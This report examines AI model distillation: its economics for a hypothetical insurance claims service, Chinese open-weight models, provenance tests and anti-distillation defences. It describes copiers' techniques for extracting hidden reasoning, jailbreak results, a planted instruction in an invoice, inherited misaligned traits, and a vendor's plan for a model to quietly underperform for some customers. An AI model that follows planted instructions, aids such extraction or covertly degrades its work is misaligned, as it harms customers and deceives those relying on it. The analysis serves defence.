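Customers can also suffer when a provider doesn't go bankrupt. A buyer might acquire the claims reader for its staff and close the product. A company with two years of cash left will look for savings long before the money runs out, perhaps in support or security, where customers may not notice the cuts at first.

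### Customers also gain from cheaper copies

At $0.70 a claim, an insurer with 2.5 million claims a year saves $750,000. The claims reader's four customers together save $3 million, which turns its $0.5 million profit into a $2.5 million loss. The copy is good for the insurers as long as a reliable provider still sells the service.

The same is true of models in general. Taboga cites an estimate that moving more work to open models would be worth about $25 billion a year to the global AI economy. Even Anthropic calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Taboga compares open models with the free software of the 1990s, which made the commercial internet cheaper to build and created new demand for paid products. However, companies whose main product had a free substitute lost money.

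The main objection is that copying takes the money that pays for new models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* argues that a copier that publishes its model in effect subsidises the whole market at the expense of US developers, who need subscriptions and API fees to recover their training costs. If developers invest less as a result, customers get today's models cheaply but wait longer for better ones.

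Economic research partly supports this argument. Zhang and colleagues estimate that developers already invest too little from society's point of view, because the buyers of a better model keep much of its value. Copying that reduced developers' returns further would presumably make this worse. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), however, finds in a mathematical model that open-weight alternatives lower the fees a developer can charge without changing how much it invests in safety. That finding does not establish whether a developer would still pay to train its next model.

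Investment has not fallen so far. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that developers use, had revenue of $82 billion in the quarter ending in April 2026, up from $44 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. Developers might have spent more without copying, but nobody can measure that.

For the insurer, the more immediate objection is that the service might stop. Without summaries, an extra five minutes on each of 10,000 files would add about 830 hours of work a day, or $42,000 at an assumed $50 an hour. After 18 working days, that would cancel out the $750,000 the insurer saves in a year from the lower price. If it could have a replacement running within a week, it would still be more than $500,000 ahead, but if that took six months, the extra work would cost about $5 million.

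## What if the service itself runs on a copied model?

The cheaper model that would save the claims reader $2 million a year could well be Alibaba's Qwen or Moonshot's Kimi, and Anthropic accuses both companies of distilling Claude. For the insurer, though, where the model runs matters more than what its developer trained it on. If the claims reader runs the downloaded weights on its own servers, the claims stay there. If it sends claims to the developer's API, the developer may secretly pass them on, as Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek did. An outsider can often identify the model a product started from, but can rarely show that the model learned from Claude's answers.

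### How common are these models?

The House report of November 20, 2026 is the most detailed public account of Chinese open-weight models in American business. John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican committee chairmen who wrote it, want the government to support American open-weight models and keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work, so they have a reason to make American dependence on Chinese models look large.

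According to Bot Mutiny, the chairmen say Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* gives a higher share for one router, whose users tend to compare prices. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, counts more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen.

None of these figures measures how much business software runs on Chinese models. Many downloaded models are only tested, and a single download can serve millions of customers. The chairmen admit that much of this use is hard to track, because a company can run the weights without signing or paying for anything. Airbnb and DoorDash told the chairmen that they had not paid any Chinese developer.

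The figures also don't show how many of the models are copies. Anthropic's accusation against Alibaba concerns Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, so an insurer should ask a service that uses Qwen which version it runs.

The committees' case studies show how widely particular companies use the models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on US servers. One helps with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, a task similar to the claims reader's work for the insurer. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

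These companies give ordinary commercial reasons. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*. DoorDash's co-founder Andy Fang said a Moonshot model offered "better quality" at a "cheaper cost" (Fortune, 2026). The chairmen partly agree, since the best American open-weight model came tenth in the independent ranking they used, behind six Chinese ones. A year earlier, Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) found that Chinese models seemed to have caught up with their rivals or even passed them.

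*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) says that none of the three companies in the House report immediately answered a request for comment. DoorDash had replied to the committees' letter in the summer. Its spokesperson said the company supports American leadership in AI and wants the technology to benefit the real economy, not just the largest companies, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language article *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI,美议员忍不了* (2026). Chinese industry experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash* (2026) called the inquiry politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

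The chairmen also argue that China is deliberately building dependence. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a plan of "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". This argument applies better to customers of a Chinese API than to companies that hold the model weights. Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but it cannot take back weights that Airbnb has already downloaded.

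The chairmen's security findings mix risks to providers with risks of criminal misuse. Researchers found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics, which could harm a provider that uses them for programming. The chairmen also cite a test that cut the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%, at an estimated cost of $4,400. That change makes the model more useful to criminals, but it does not make a provider's unmodified copy less safe.

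### A product that left out its base model

Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning its Kimi base. A developer named Fynn then found an internal identifier referring to Kimi in Cursor's API responses, according to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits the discovery to Kimi employees who examined the model. Both accounts could be true, and in both the information came from outside Cursor.

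Cursor confirmed it within days. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing power used for the final model had gone into the Kimi base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). A co-founder conceded that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi.

Cursor apparently had permission to use the model. Willison (2026) quotes a statement from Moonshot that congratulates Cursor and describes an authorised commercial arrangement through Fireworks AI, a US company that hosts models. Cursor's only failure was not disclosing the model's origin. A customer who asked whose model it used might have been told "our own", which was about three quarters true by computing power but left out Moonshot's role, which the customer needed to know.

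The claims reader could easily give the same kind of answer. It considers its classifier its own because it fine-tuned the weights, but it started from someone else's open-weight model. If that model was Qwen, the insurer depends on Alibaba's work even if the claims reader drafts every summary with an American model.

### Requests that secretly went to Claude

The most serious documented harm to users of these models involves their data. Anthropic's September report describes three Chinese companies that sent their customers' material to Claude.

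| Company | What it sent to Claude | Who wrote the customer's answer | What some of the material contained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Almost 300,000 live requests in ten days | Claude | Camera footage tracking one person in Chengdu; code and working credentials from several Chinese companies |
| DeepSeek | Live requests from some users of coding tools | Claude | Plans for a Chinese company's flagship AI programme; working credentials for a Russian government database |
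| Xiaomi | More than 400,000 requests, from replaying saved sessions | Xiaomi's MiMo | Names, contact details and company data of hundreds of users |

Moonshot showed Claude's answers to customers who thought they were using Kimi. Its fraudulent accounts appeared to be mainly in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic thinks a person who uploaded camera footage was probably affiliated with the Chinese military.

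DeepSeek identified users of coding tools by searching incoming requests for text that the tools insert. Some of the requests it relayed came from engineers building a tool for a Chinese police bureau to compare people's movements with police records by national ID number.

Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free, and then extended the offer, to collect sessions from foreign developers. Its reason is that most of the copying began just as the trial was ending. The timing is suggestive, but companies also extend free trials to attract customers.

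Anthropic does not know whether Moonshot told its customers, and says only that DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware. It reports "no indication" that Xiaomi's sessions exposed Americans' data, which is weaker than finding that they did not. Anthropic does not name the routers that many of those sessions came through, so a provider cannot look up whether its own router was involved. Anthropic's logs are the only public evidence for these cases.

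Anthropic knows what was in the relayed requests because it could read them. If the claims reader had been using Kimi through Moonshot's API, those requests could have included policyholders' medical notes.

Relaying would also undermine the claims reader's tests. Suppose it tested Kimi on 1,000 old claims during those ten days and got good results. Claude might have written some of those summaries. Once Anthropic banned the accounts, the summaries could get worse without any announced change to Kimi.

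None of this can happen if the model runs on the claims reader's own servers with no connection to the model's developer. The House committees acknowledge that hosting Chinese models in the United States greatly reduces the risk of sending user data to China. The same Kimi weights can therefore be a serious privacy risk when used through Moonshot's API but a much smaller one on a server the claims reader controls.

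### Do safeguards survive copying?

Anthropic writes that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer" when someone distils the model, but it published no measurements with this claim. Part of the claim must be true, because some of the safeguards are outside the model and a student model cannot learn them from Claude's answers. These include separate classifiers that block requests and identity checks on suspicious accounts.

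A student model can learn to refuse if its training data contains refusals, because refusals are text like any other answer. Early imitation experiments suggest this works. Gudibande's group found in 2023 that students trained on ChatGPT's answers wrote less toxic text than the models they started from. But someone copying a model for its coding skills has little reason to collect refusals and may filter them out.

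Jahan and Sun's medical copy, described earlier, shows what can happen without them. Its rate of harmful answers was 86%, higher than its teacher's and almost twice the 46% of the Llama model it started from. Training on harmless medical exchanges apparently removed some of the caution the Llama model already had.

Tests of Chinese models are consistent with this but do not isolate the cause. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models*. When testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around refusals, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. The gap may exist because DeepSeek put less work into safety training. To show that distillation caused it, the testers would have needed to compare R1 with a version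 trained without answers from US models.

In the same evaluation, agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than agents built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work. This matters more to an insurer, because a dishonest policyholder could hide a line in a repair invoice telling the model to mark the claim as urgent or leave out an earlier one. The claims reader can test for this directly by planting such lines in 200 old claims and counting how many change the summary, which would be more informative to the insurer than knowing the model's country of origin or which models it was derived from.

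A student model may also pick up its teacher's hidden flaws. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and then had it write only sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. In another experiment, the teacher had learned to behave badly, and the researchers filtered out numbers with bad associations. The student still gave harmful or hostile answers almost 10% of the time.

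The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. As far as anyone knows, Claude and Qwen do not share a base, so these experiments give little reason to expect Qwen to have inherited hidden traits from Claude. The risk is greater when a provider trains an open-weight model on answers from another version of the same model. Reading the training data would not reveal the problem.

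### How far can a customer trace a model's ancestry?

A developer can derive a model from another by starting from its weights, as Cursor did with Kimi, or by training on its answers. Published tests detect reused weights fairly well but detect training on another model's answers poorly.

The simplest test is to ask the model what it is, but the answer is weak evidence. In December 2024, users noticed that DeepSeek's V3 often called itself ChatGPT. DeepSeek may have trained it on ChatGPT's answers deliberately, or just on web pages that contained them. If a Kimi model calls itself Claude, another possible explanation is that its developer, Moonshot, forwarded the question to Claude. Getting the expected name proves nothing either, because one line in a system prompt can change the name a model gives.

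It is much easier to tell whether one model was derived from another when both sets of weights are available. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) relies on the fact that the units inside a network can be shuffled, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. Two models trained separately therefore have no reason to have matching units in the same positions, but a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

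The test measures how similar the two models are, then shuffles one of them many times and measures again after each shuffle. If the original order gives a closer match than all of 999 shuffles, the chance of this happening with two unrelated models is 1 in 1,000. When tried on all 210 possible pairs of 21 open-weight models, the tests identified every related pair.

An insurer will not have the claims reader's weights, but it can send it questions. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test of whether a suspect model agrees with a possible parent more often than unrelated models do. Across more than 600 models, 90% to 95% of those the test flagged were descendants, and it found 80% to 90% of all the descendants. The largest of these models had 4 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi has, and a product that returns only claim summaries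 gives a tester less to compare.

A student that learned only from text has none of its teacher's weights, so the shuffling test would classify the two models as unrelated. Researchers have to look for similarities in their writing instead. *Who Taught You That?* (Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, 2025) found that shared phrases did not reliably identify a student's teacher, but that students did imitate their teacher's habitual sentence patterns. The method chooses from a list of possible teachers, so it cannot identify one that is missing from the list.

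A classifier that identifies models by their style can have a low error rate and still not show whether one model was distilled from another. In *Detecting Stylistic Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers at the company Copyleaks attributed 74.2% of DeepSeek R1's texts to OpenAI's models, using a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.04%. That rate measures how often the classifier attributes a text to the wrong one of the model families it knows. It doesn't measure how often a model can acquire a similar style without distillation, for example from public web pages or similar human feedback.

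*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) also offers a test for secretly substituted models. The test sends the same prompts to an API and to a reference copy of the weights, collects about ten answers to each prompt, and compares the two sets. It caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time. Of 31 commercial services that offered Llama models, 11 gave answers that did not match Meta's published weights. The test does not identify the cause of a mismatch, and some of the differences may have come from compressing the model to save money.

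| Question | What the tester needs | Measured performance |
|---|---|---|
| Does this model descend from that one's weights? | Both sets of weights | Found every related pair among 210 |
| The same, from answers alone | Enough free-form answers from both | Missed 10% to 20% of descendants; 5% to 10% of those flagged were unrelated |
| Is the API running the advertised weights? | The published weights and about ten answers per prompt | Caught a typical alteration 77.4% of the time |
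| Did it learn from another model's answers? | Its answers and a list of possible teachers | No established error rate for commercial models |

The claims reader could use the third test on Kimi, because Moonshot publishes the weights. But a company that relays only some requests can evade the test. A tester who sent DeepSeek plain questions would have missed the relaying, because DeepSeek picked out users of coding tools. The test prompts therefore have to look like the claims reader's real traffic and arrive through the same router and software.

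### What a wrong or missing answer can cost

Which model a service runs on already matters for companies that sell to the US government. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that on July 24, 2026, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems. The department made the order public only in October. Agencies can ask for exceptions, and the order does not cover national security systems. Private companies can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

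The order extends to "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". A claims-reading service that ran on DeepSeek would presumably be covered, even if it never showed the name. That phrase alone does not settle how many steps removed from DeepSeek a product must be to fall outside the order. For example, DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-weight model started as one of Alibaba's Qwen models, and a third company may have trained another model on the distilled model's answers.

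The ban depends on who developed the model, regardless of whether the developer copied anything. It does not cover Kimi or Qwen, although Anthropic accuses the developers of both of distilling Claude. A provider that can name its base models can at least work out quickly whether a ban like this affects it. If the claims reader lost just one of its four insurers because it couldn't name its base models, it would start losing money.

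An insurer or regulator could also insist on a replacement. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most others almost immediately. The chairmen compare the problem to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. Replacing a model requires no new radios or towers, so the comparison probably overstates the cost. Finding the models may be harder, because anyone can rename a model and build it into another product.

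The claims reader's drafting model is easy to replace, provided a substitute has been tested. The classifier is harder to replace because its weights cannot move to a different base model. If the provider kept the several thousand claims that adjusters sorted, it can train a replacement on another open-weight model. If it kept only the finished weights, experienced adjusters must sort thousands of claims again while the insurer waits.

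## Which defences protect a model, and how well do they work?

A developer can protect a model from being copied through its answers in four ways: return less information, look for customers who are harvesting answers, make the answers less useful for training, or mark them so that it can later recognise a model trained on them. The best evidence is for hiding the reasoning trace, which Anthropic and OpenAI both became much better at in the autumn of 2026. Most of the other defences work against one method of copying but fail against another. No published defence yet makes answers useless to a copier while keeping them fully useful to a paying customer.

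### Returning less

The oldest defence is to return an answer without the scores behind it. The claims reader's classifier can return "water damage" without the 86.7%. A copier can make up for the missing scores by sending more queries. Tramèr and colleagues copied models from labels alone, but some types of model needed up to 100 times as many queries. At $1 a claim, that could raise the cost of an $11,000 copy to as much as $1.1 million.

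For a language model, hiding the reasoning trace matters more than withholding scores. *The text in Claude Code's "Extended Thinking" output is not authentic* (patrick, 2026), a personal blog post, reports that a search for Claude's reasoning in the logs of a coding session found a 600-character encrypted block with no readable text. Anthropic holds the key, and customers need an enterprise agreement to get the whole trace.

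Hiding the trace makes copies weaker. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许), a Chinese-language account of Anthropic's October results, reports that a student trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. A student trained on summarised traces scored 71.8%, solving 43 fewer problems. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI ran a similar comparison on coding and defensive security tasks and also found that students learned more from exact traces than from summaries. Still, a copier who gets only summaries can train a useful model.

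### How copiers get at hidden reasoning

A copier who can't see a model's original reasoning trace can ask the model to write a new one. In the campaign that Anthropic described in February, DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. The new trace may differ from the original, but a student model can still be trained on it, so encrypting the original doesn't prevent this kind of copying. Anthropic built classifiers to recognise such requests.

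The campaigns of summer 2026 targeted the original trace by getting the model to write out its own encrypted reasoning, as described earlier. This worked because a customer's software sends the earlier conversation, including the encrypted block, back with each new request, and a copier could edit that history.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both made it harder to copy their models' reasoning through the API. 许 reports that API accounts opened after August 31, 2026 cannot edit the conversation history on Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5. Older Claude models cannot read the newer models' reasoning, and only the organisation that made the original request can use the reasoning from Claude Sonnet 5.5. OpenAI's API drops the reasoning whenever someone changes an earlier message. It also scans the instructions that a model sends to other software, because a copier could have the model hide its reasoning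 there.

The August date may leave a gap if accounts opened before it can still edit their history. In that case, a key stolen from an established company such as the claims reader would be more useful to a copier than a new account.

Anthropic's second layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks extraction attempts, with a false-alarm rate that the company puts below 0.1%. It has caught people asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language or write it inside particular tags. The third layer penalises repeated attempts. Anthropic tightens usage limits for accounts that keep trying, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its more accurate safeguards block.

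### What the autumn results measure

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives "early evidence" that the new methods cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%. This figure covers only "the number of reasoning tokens extracted by distillers", which is now 10 to 100 times lower, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). It excludes final answers and the grades that Claude gives to a student model's work, and it does not measure how good the resulting student models are.

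Anthropic can also count only the extraction it recognises. If a copier invents a method that nobody at Anthropic has seen, the total omits the tokens taken that way, and the defence looks better than it is. The result is therefore good evidence of how well the defence works against the methods Anthropic knew about in October, but little evidence of how well it would work against new ones.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes defences in the model's training, in filters around the model and in the enforcement of the company's rules. OpenAI also attacked its own models and counted how often the attacks succeeded. O’Shei reports the success rates for extracting reasoning from earlier requests. The rates for the current request deserve less trust because they come from DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), a brief that the site labels as machine-generated. The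 last column is calculated by division.

| What the attacker wants | Defences | Success rate | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from an earlier request | GPT-6 Astra | 54.0% | 1.9 |
| Reasoning from an earlier request | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.2% | 500 |
| Reasoning from the current request | Before the upgrade | 22.9% | 4.4 |
| Reasoning from the current request | After the upgrade | 0.9% | 111 |

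The s1 experiment used 1,000 traces. Collecting that many from earlier requests would have taken about 1,850 attempts on GPT-6 Astra and would take 500,000 on GPT-6.2 Astra. At an assumed five cents per attempt, the cost rises from $93 to $25,000, which a large company could easily afford. But 500,000 attempts are much harder to hide than 1,850. The campaign that OpenAI caught in July sent 16,000 prompts over two days. At GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate of 0.2%, it would have collected 32 traces.

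A copier can also have enough traces left to train a model after a defence removes 99% of them, so the copy will not necessarily be 99% less capable. Alibaba's campaign came to more than 151 million exchanges. If each had yielded a trace, a 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million, almost twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled models. That is an upper limit, since many exchanges were probably duplicates or failures.

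There is little independent evidence that the defences work. Z.AI's delay in releasing GLM-5.5 could be a sign that they do, but the new limits on computing power could also explain it. Copiers can also switch to a less well protected model, so Anthropic has asked other developers and hosts to build similar defences.

### Spotting the harvest

Developers can look for copying in the requests themselves. A simple statistical test compares one account's traffic with normal traffic. Software turns each request into a list of numbers, so that similar requests have similar lists, and then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

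MMD² = average similarity within normal traffic + average similarity within the account − 2 × average similarity between the two

Suppose normal requests have an average similarity of 0.60 to one another. A copier's software writes 1,000 questions from one template, with an average similarity of 0.80 to one another and 0.55 to normal traffic. The result is 0.60 + 0.80 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.30, well above zero. An account that sends ordinary questions might have averages of 0.61 among its own questions and 0.60 to normal traffic, for a result of 0.01. The developer picks a threshold between these results by running the test on traffic it knows to be legitimate.

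Liu and colleagues included this detector, MMD, in their 2026 benchmark, along with two older ones, PRADA and SEAT. MMD and SEAT recognised QEDKS, a copying method that starts with a few questions and has software write follow-ups. They could barely distinguish honest use from plain copying, where the copier picks questions from an existing pool. Two members of the benchmark team had helped to invent MMD, so they had no reason to understate its performance.

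This failure is serious for the claims reader. A competitor that generates burst-pipe claims from a template might trigger such a test, but one that submits real claims would not, because normal traffic also consists of real claims.

Frontier developers can look for patterns across thousands of accounts, an advantage the benchmark leaves out. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its insights with complete reasoning. One such request is harmless, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same skill, show that the accounts are coordinated.

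Copiers respond by spreading their queries across proxy networks of many accounts, which Anthropic calls "hydra clusters" because a new account replaces each banned one. According to 许, Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and caught some within two hours of their first attack, while DoNews puts OpenAI's bans at thousands to tens of thousands a week. At the peak of Alibaba's campaign, accounts averaged at most about 860 exchanges a day, or 72 in two hours. At that rate, a network of 20,000 accounts could collect 1.4 million exchanges even if every account lasted only two hours. Fast bans help most when new accounts are hard to get, and Anthropic has tightened its checks on the routes that fraudsters used most, which are educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups.

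Slow and thinly spread campaigns take longer to find. OpenAI says the earliest activity in its July case was in the first week of the month, about three weeks before it shut the operation down. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise developers to watch for new accounts that go straight to their maximum usage and to compare records with cloud platforms and routers. Attackers can evade the first check by starting slowly. Comparing records is harder to evade, but it depends on companies sharing records that their customers may have paid them to keep private.

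### Spoiling the answers

A developer could let a copier collect answers but alter the answers so that a model trained on them learns poorly. Jiang (2026) tested nine such defences in *DistillGuard*. The defences paraphrased the answers, replaced some with deliberately wrong ones, cut them short or removed the reasoning. The teacher was Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, and the student was the smaller Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which trained on the teacher's answers to 10,000 prompts about mathematics, programming and general tasks.

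The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The student's scores are for competition mathematics, Python programming and conversation. The last column gives the average fall in the quality of the teacher's answers.

| Defence | Maths | Programming | Conversation (out of 10) | Loss to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | n/a |
| Free paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 | 7.0% |
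| 30% of answers wrong on purpose | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 | 9.8% |
| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 | 4.6% |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 | 31.1% |

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that seriously reduced the student model's performance, and it did so only in mathematics. Giving wrong answers to 30% of the prompts lowered the student's maths score by about one point. A provider that gave customers wrong answers that often would soon lose them.

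The large effect in the last row may overstate what a developer would gain by hiding the trace and returning the answer intact. Jiang's teacher wrote out its full solution, and the defence then removed the working. The final answers should have survived, yet the teacher's own maths score fell from 78.4% to 12.6%. The defence must often have removed the answer as well, or left it in a form that the marking software could not read. If so, the student trained partly on broken answers, which would have harmed it more than hiding the trace alone.

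The weak results may also understate what defences can do. The student was already a capable model, and the results don't include its scores before training. If the teacher's answers added little, spoiling them could not take much away. Jiang also notes that both models came from the same family, which may make copying easier, and that the copier was naive. A more sophisticated copier could check mathematical answers with a solver, run code against tests, or ask each question several times and keep the most common answer.

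More refined methods interfere while the model is writing. In antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues proposed in 2025, the developer keeps a small stand-in for the copier's student. It estimates how much each candidate token would harm that student's learning, and shifts the teacher towards the harmful ones:

new weight of a token = its usual probability × e^(λ × estimated harm)

Suppose the model is choosing between two words with probabilities of 55% and 45%, the harm scores are 0 and 1, and the defence strength, λ, is 0.5. The weights become 0.55 and 0.74, so the model picks the second word 57% of the time, up from 45%. The reader may not care which word appears, but over thousands of answers these small shifts are supposed to impair the student's training.

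Defences that aim to make a model's answers less useful for training weaken only some copies, depending on how the copier trains the student model. In the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, antidistillation sampling weakened copies made with QEDKS but had little effect on those made with plain training or with SODA, a method that teaches the student to prefer the teacher's answers to its own. Another defence, DOGe, which retrains part of the teacher to give answers that are harder to learn from, had similarly mixed results. Rewriting the reasoning traces worked more consistently but did only modest damage. Developers can't choose the copier's training method, and these defences work worst against plain training, which is also the easiest method to use.

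A copier that suspects a spoiled harvest can also use the weighting method of Allouah and colleagues to give the damaging answers less influence.

Anthropic has also announced a defence that targets the customer's project rather than the training data. In a June 2026 statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that Claude Fable 5's safeguards will quietly make the model less effective when customers use it to develop competing models. The safeguards may alter the prompt or adjust the model's internal workings, and Anthropic expected them to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Its measures against distillation attempts, by contrast, are visible to the user. Hiding the safeguards makes it harder for a copier to adapt, but also for a customer to find out why its results got worse.

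### Marking the answers

A watermark may allow the developer to prove copying afterwards, though it does not prevent it. In a common design, a secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" halves, with a new division at every step, and the model chooses green words slightly more often. The text looks normal to anyone without the key, but a student model trained on enough of it may also choose green words more often.

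To test a suspect model, the developer collects N tokens of its writing and counts the green ones, G. An unmarked model should produce about half, so the test is:

z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

With 560 green tokens out of 1,000, z is 60 / 15.8 = 3.8, and a score that high would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. If only 51% of tokens are green, z is just 0.6 for 1,000 tokens but 6.3 for 100,000. So a developer can detect a weak mark if it can get enough text from the suspect.

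A student model may not inherit the watermark. Liu and colleagues tested three watermarking schemes. GINSEW, which hides a repeating signal in the word probabilities, gave its clearest result on copies made with QEDKS. ADFP often left no trace. With Radioactivity, the watermarked student sometimes looked less suspicious than an unmarked one.

A copier can also rewrite the answers before training. The benchmark tested this with plain copying and the Radioactivity mark:

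| What the student trained on | Accuracy | Similarity to the teacher's writing |
|---|---|---|
| Marked answers | 58.1% | 0.377 |
| The same answers, paraphrased by software | 56.1% | 0.173 |
| The same answers, translated into French and back | 48.6% | 0.088 |

Both kinds of rewriting weakened the mark, and translation weakened it more. Liu and colleagues stress that rewriting also has a drawback for the copier, because it makes the student less like its teacher. For a commercial copier, the drawbacks of paraphrasing seem small. Paraphrasing lowered accuracy by two points, and a company that wants to avoid detection has no reason to mind if its model sounds less like the original.

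The claims reader's 500-token summary is long enough to carry a watermark, but adding one requires control over how the model selects words. The classifier's answer is a single category, such as "water damage", which is too short to carry one. The tests of a model's ancestry described earlier need no watermark, but DuFFin, the one Liu and colleagues tried, did not reliably rank copied models above unrelated ones.

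### Protecting the weights file

All of these defences concern answers. Weight theft calls for ordinary security, applied to an unusually valuable file.

The usual standard for judging defences against weight theft comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing staff to tampering with hardware, and defines five levels of security by the attacker each should defeat.

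| Level | Attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur |
| 2 | A professional criminal looking for easy targets |
| 3 | An organised crime group or an insider |
| 4 | A leading state intelligence service on a routine operation |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The researchers thought that no developer could reach level 5 at the time without help from national security agencies.

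They first recommend that a developer control access to the weights by keeping few copies, letting few people read them and making it impossible for any one person to take them out. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that it required two people to approve access to its model weights and had started to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

That speed limit works because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes. If the system can send out only one megabyte a second, stealing them takes 23 days, which gives the developer time to notice. A 2,000-token answer is only a few kilobytes, so it takes a few milliseconds to send.

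Encryption protects stored weights, but a normal computer has to decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing reduces this exposure by keeping the weights encrypted everywhere outside a protected area. The owner releases the key only after receiving proof from the hardware that it is running approved software. A cloud administrator could then run the model without being able to read its weights, which is useful to a developer whose model sits in several companies' data centres. Confidential computing does not protect against distillation, because the model still has to give its answers to paying customers.

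### What a provider can do itself

The claims reader can protect its own additions, and most of the measures are cheap. It cannot hide Claude's reasoning or ban another company's accounts.

Protecting API keys comes first, because a thief can use one within minutes. The criminal who searched 1.8 million Android apps for keys used TruffleHog, a scanner that anyone can download, so the claims reader's developers can run it on their own code before each release. The key belongs on the claims reader's server, never in an app on an adjuster's phone. Anthropic describes an intruder who went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours, so checking the monthly bill would reveal a theft far too late.

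An alarm on daily output tokens would work better. The insurer's 10,000 summaries use about five million output tokens a day. The thief imagined earlier would add 1.7 million with 860 long answers, so if the claims reader sets its alarm at six million, the thief would set it off on the first day. A surge in claims after a storm might also set it off, so the alarm should go to a person before anything shuts down. Giving each insurer a separate key would narrow the search for the source of the extra tokens.

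It is safest to assume that a determined user will get the system prompt, so it should never contain passwords or customers' names. Important rules can move into ordinary software. If every claim above $50,000 must go to a senior adjuster, the program can enforce that after the model has finished, and the model cannot reveal a rule it was never given. The claims reader can also block any answer that repeats a dozen consecutive words of the prompt. This filter will stop only users who make little effort, because others could ask for the prompt in French, just as copiers asked Claude to translate its reasoning.

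Before searching the retrieval store, the software should check which past claims a login may see, so that one insurer's cases never reach another insurer's requests. Instructing the model to keep insurers' cases separate is a much weaker defence, because a user can prompt a model to ignore its instructions. Removing names and addresses from the stored claims limits the harm when a claim does leak.

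A daily limit helps against wholesale copying. An adjuster who handles 25 claims a day, with three similar cases fetched for each, sees at most 75 past claims. At that rate, one login would need 267 working days to go through a store of 20,000. The provider could also plant a few invented cases in the store, such as a flooded bakery on a street that does not exist. If a competitor's product ever mentions that bakery, the provider will know the information came from its store.

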